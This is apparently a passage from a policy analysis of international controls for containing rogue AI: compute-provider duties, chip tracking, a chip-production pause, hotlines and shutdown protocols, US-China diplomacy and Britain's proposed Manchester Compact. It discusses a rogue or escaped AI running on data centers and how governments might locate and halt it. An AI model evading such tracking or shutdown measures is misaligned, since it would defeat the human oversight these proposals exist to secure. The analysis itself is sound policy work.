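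Another weakness of the plan to draft agreements early is that, to make drafting easier, it leaves enforcement and cost-sharing until governments approve the agreement. A haven loses nothing by supporting a draft that leaves out who will punish it for refusing, and enforcement could be just as hard to negotiate during a crisis as before one.

Preparation would still help with practical questions, such as whom to call and who may order a data center to disconnect a machine. Under the plan, companies would also set up emergency channels with governments and agree in advance on when to shut down a model, because they know the most about how their models fail.

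### Designs for international controls

The simplest agreement would require computing providers in every member country to identify their customers and to take down a rogue AI when asked. Countries that don't join would be harder to deal with, since their providers could attract the customers that providers in member countries turn away.

Members of an international agreement could restrict trade with countries that stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred members from trading in those chemicals with non-members, so a country that didn't join lost suppliers and customers. Members of an AI agreement could similarly bar their companies from renting computing power from cloud providers that don't check their customers, or from selling chips to those providers. The Financial Action Task Force's grey list, which names countries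 with weak controls on money laundering, exerts similar pressure through banks.

Market access conditions would have little effect on small anonymous hosts, and they could cause resentment. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developing countries had little influence over the financial rules written after 2008, even though the crisis had hurt them too. Small countries might be more willing to cooperate if they helped write the rules for AI.

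The most detailed list of technical controls is in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. The paper rates how close each control is to being usable. Governments could already record chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, inspect data centers and watch for new chip factories. Chips that report their own location were much less ready, and in July 2025 the paper put them in a category that lacked even working prototypes.

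Tracking AI chips becomes harder the longer governments wait, because more chips change hands without a record. With good records, suppliers could refuse new chips to a country that would not say where its existing ones were. But members of an international agreement couldn't inspect that country's data centers without its permission.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a more drastic plan to pause production of advanced AI chips worldwide. Chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, so rival governments could easily check from outside that they had stopped, without seeing anybody's model. That would avoid China's objection to inspections. But the plan is meant to delay more powerful AI, and it would do almost nothing about a rogue AI already running on existing chips.

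If the world acts only after AI has caused substantial harm, Barnett and colleagues propose dealing with the emergency first and then monitoring AI computing everywhere. They hope to leave home computers alone, unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous activities need very little computing. That exception could matter, because a small model can run on one gaming graphics card. Monitoring home computers would be deeply intrusive, and they rate the technology for it as far from ready.

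Nearly all the plans examined also require limits on publishing dangerous models. Governments need the will to impose these limits on their own developers, but no new technology. Licensing could require developers to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

A hotline lets one government warn another that a dangerous AI is running on its territory. Wilkinson and colleagues compare it to the line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. With a shutdown protocol, governments also agree in advance who will act on the warning and how fast.

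A hotline is very useful because it can reach countries outside an international agreement. A country might refuse to regulate its GPU market but still want to remove a rogue AI once it knew where to look. But the warning has to be believable, because a government might suspect a rival of using it as a pretext to interrupt its research or learn what was in its data centers.

| Design | What members do | Effect on a country that stays outside |
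|---|---|---|
| Common duties for computing providers | Identify renters and take down rogue AIs | None by itself, and its providers may gain customers |
| Market access conditions | Refuse to deal with providers that don't check customers | Loses foreign business, but small anonymous hosts barely notice |
| Chip tracking and licensing | Record sales and refuse chips to countries that don't cooperate | Loses future chips but keeps its old ones |
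| Pause in chip production | Close or limit advanced factories | Gets no new chips unless it can make them |
| Licensing of models | Test models before training or release | Can still publish dangerous models |
| Hotline and shutdown protocol | Send warnings and act on them | Can receive warnings, but has no duty to act |

These designs work best together. Common duties close the largest havens, market access conditions put pressure on the remaining commercial ones, and a hotline provides a way to ask for help from countries that accept neither.

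### American and Chinese positions

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements from the White House and China's State Council, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

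The channel resembles the warning convention adopted after Chernobyl but is far less detailed. Public statements don't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If American investigators traced a rogue AI to a data center in Shenzhen, they could presumably report it through the channel, but China hasn't publicly promised to shut the AI down.

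Bessent described more ambitious plans on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue's next session was due that month, but there seems to be no public account of whether it took place.

President Trump has been much less enthusiastic about rules. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

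The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı used a different word. Its report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says Trump opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because someone who opposes only global rules could still accept strict national ones, though either position would be an obstacle to a treaty.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Such appeals are easy to make when the other side is likely to refuse, and they don't show whether China would accept inspections.

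The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both governments may be able to accept a rule that doesn't slow their companies, but restrictions on chips or model releases would be a much greater sacrifice.

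The United States rejects international AI rules but is willing to apply its own rules abroad, as it did with November's export controls. Using these controls against China makes voluntary cooperation harder. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions to test improved US-China relations.

China's rules already give it some of the tools an agreement would need. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. An AI agent sold to Chinese consumers would presumably need this assessment too. But the rules don't cover systems that aren't offered to the public in China, so they don't clearly stop a developer from publishing weights for foreigners to use. Even without an international agreement, Beijing could restrict such releases to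 keep valuable technology at home.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has the most ambitious diplomatic plan, which is to seek a global AI agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for the agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

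Burnham gave more detail on November 30. In a letter dated November 29, the AI Security Institute had warned him that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

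- People can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are mainly duties for developers. The announcement doesn't mention cloud companies, cryptocurrency or penalties for countries that don't join. Keeping AI from bad actors could eventually justify limits on open weights, though. The announcement may still be a sensible start, because quick reporting would help other governments find a rogue AI, and a developer that intervenes promptly could prevent an escape.

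Britain plans to seek international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States, by contrast, banned foreign bribery first and then spent 20 years persuading other countries to follow. Waiting means British companies won't face stricter rules than their competitors in the meantime. But it also leaves Britain without a working law for others to copy, and lets any large country delay British rules by delaying the agreement.

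Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. American participation matters most for rented computing, because American companies own most of the world's advanced AI computing. An agreement without China could still cover most large clouds. China is at least as important for open-weight models, since its developers publish many of the best ones.

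The British government has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help with testing. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, and they have yet to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
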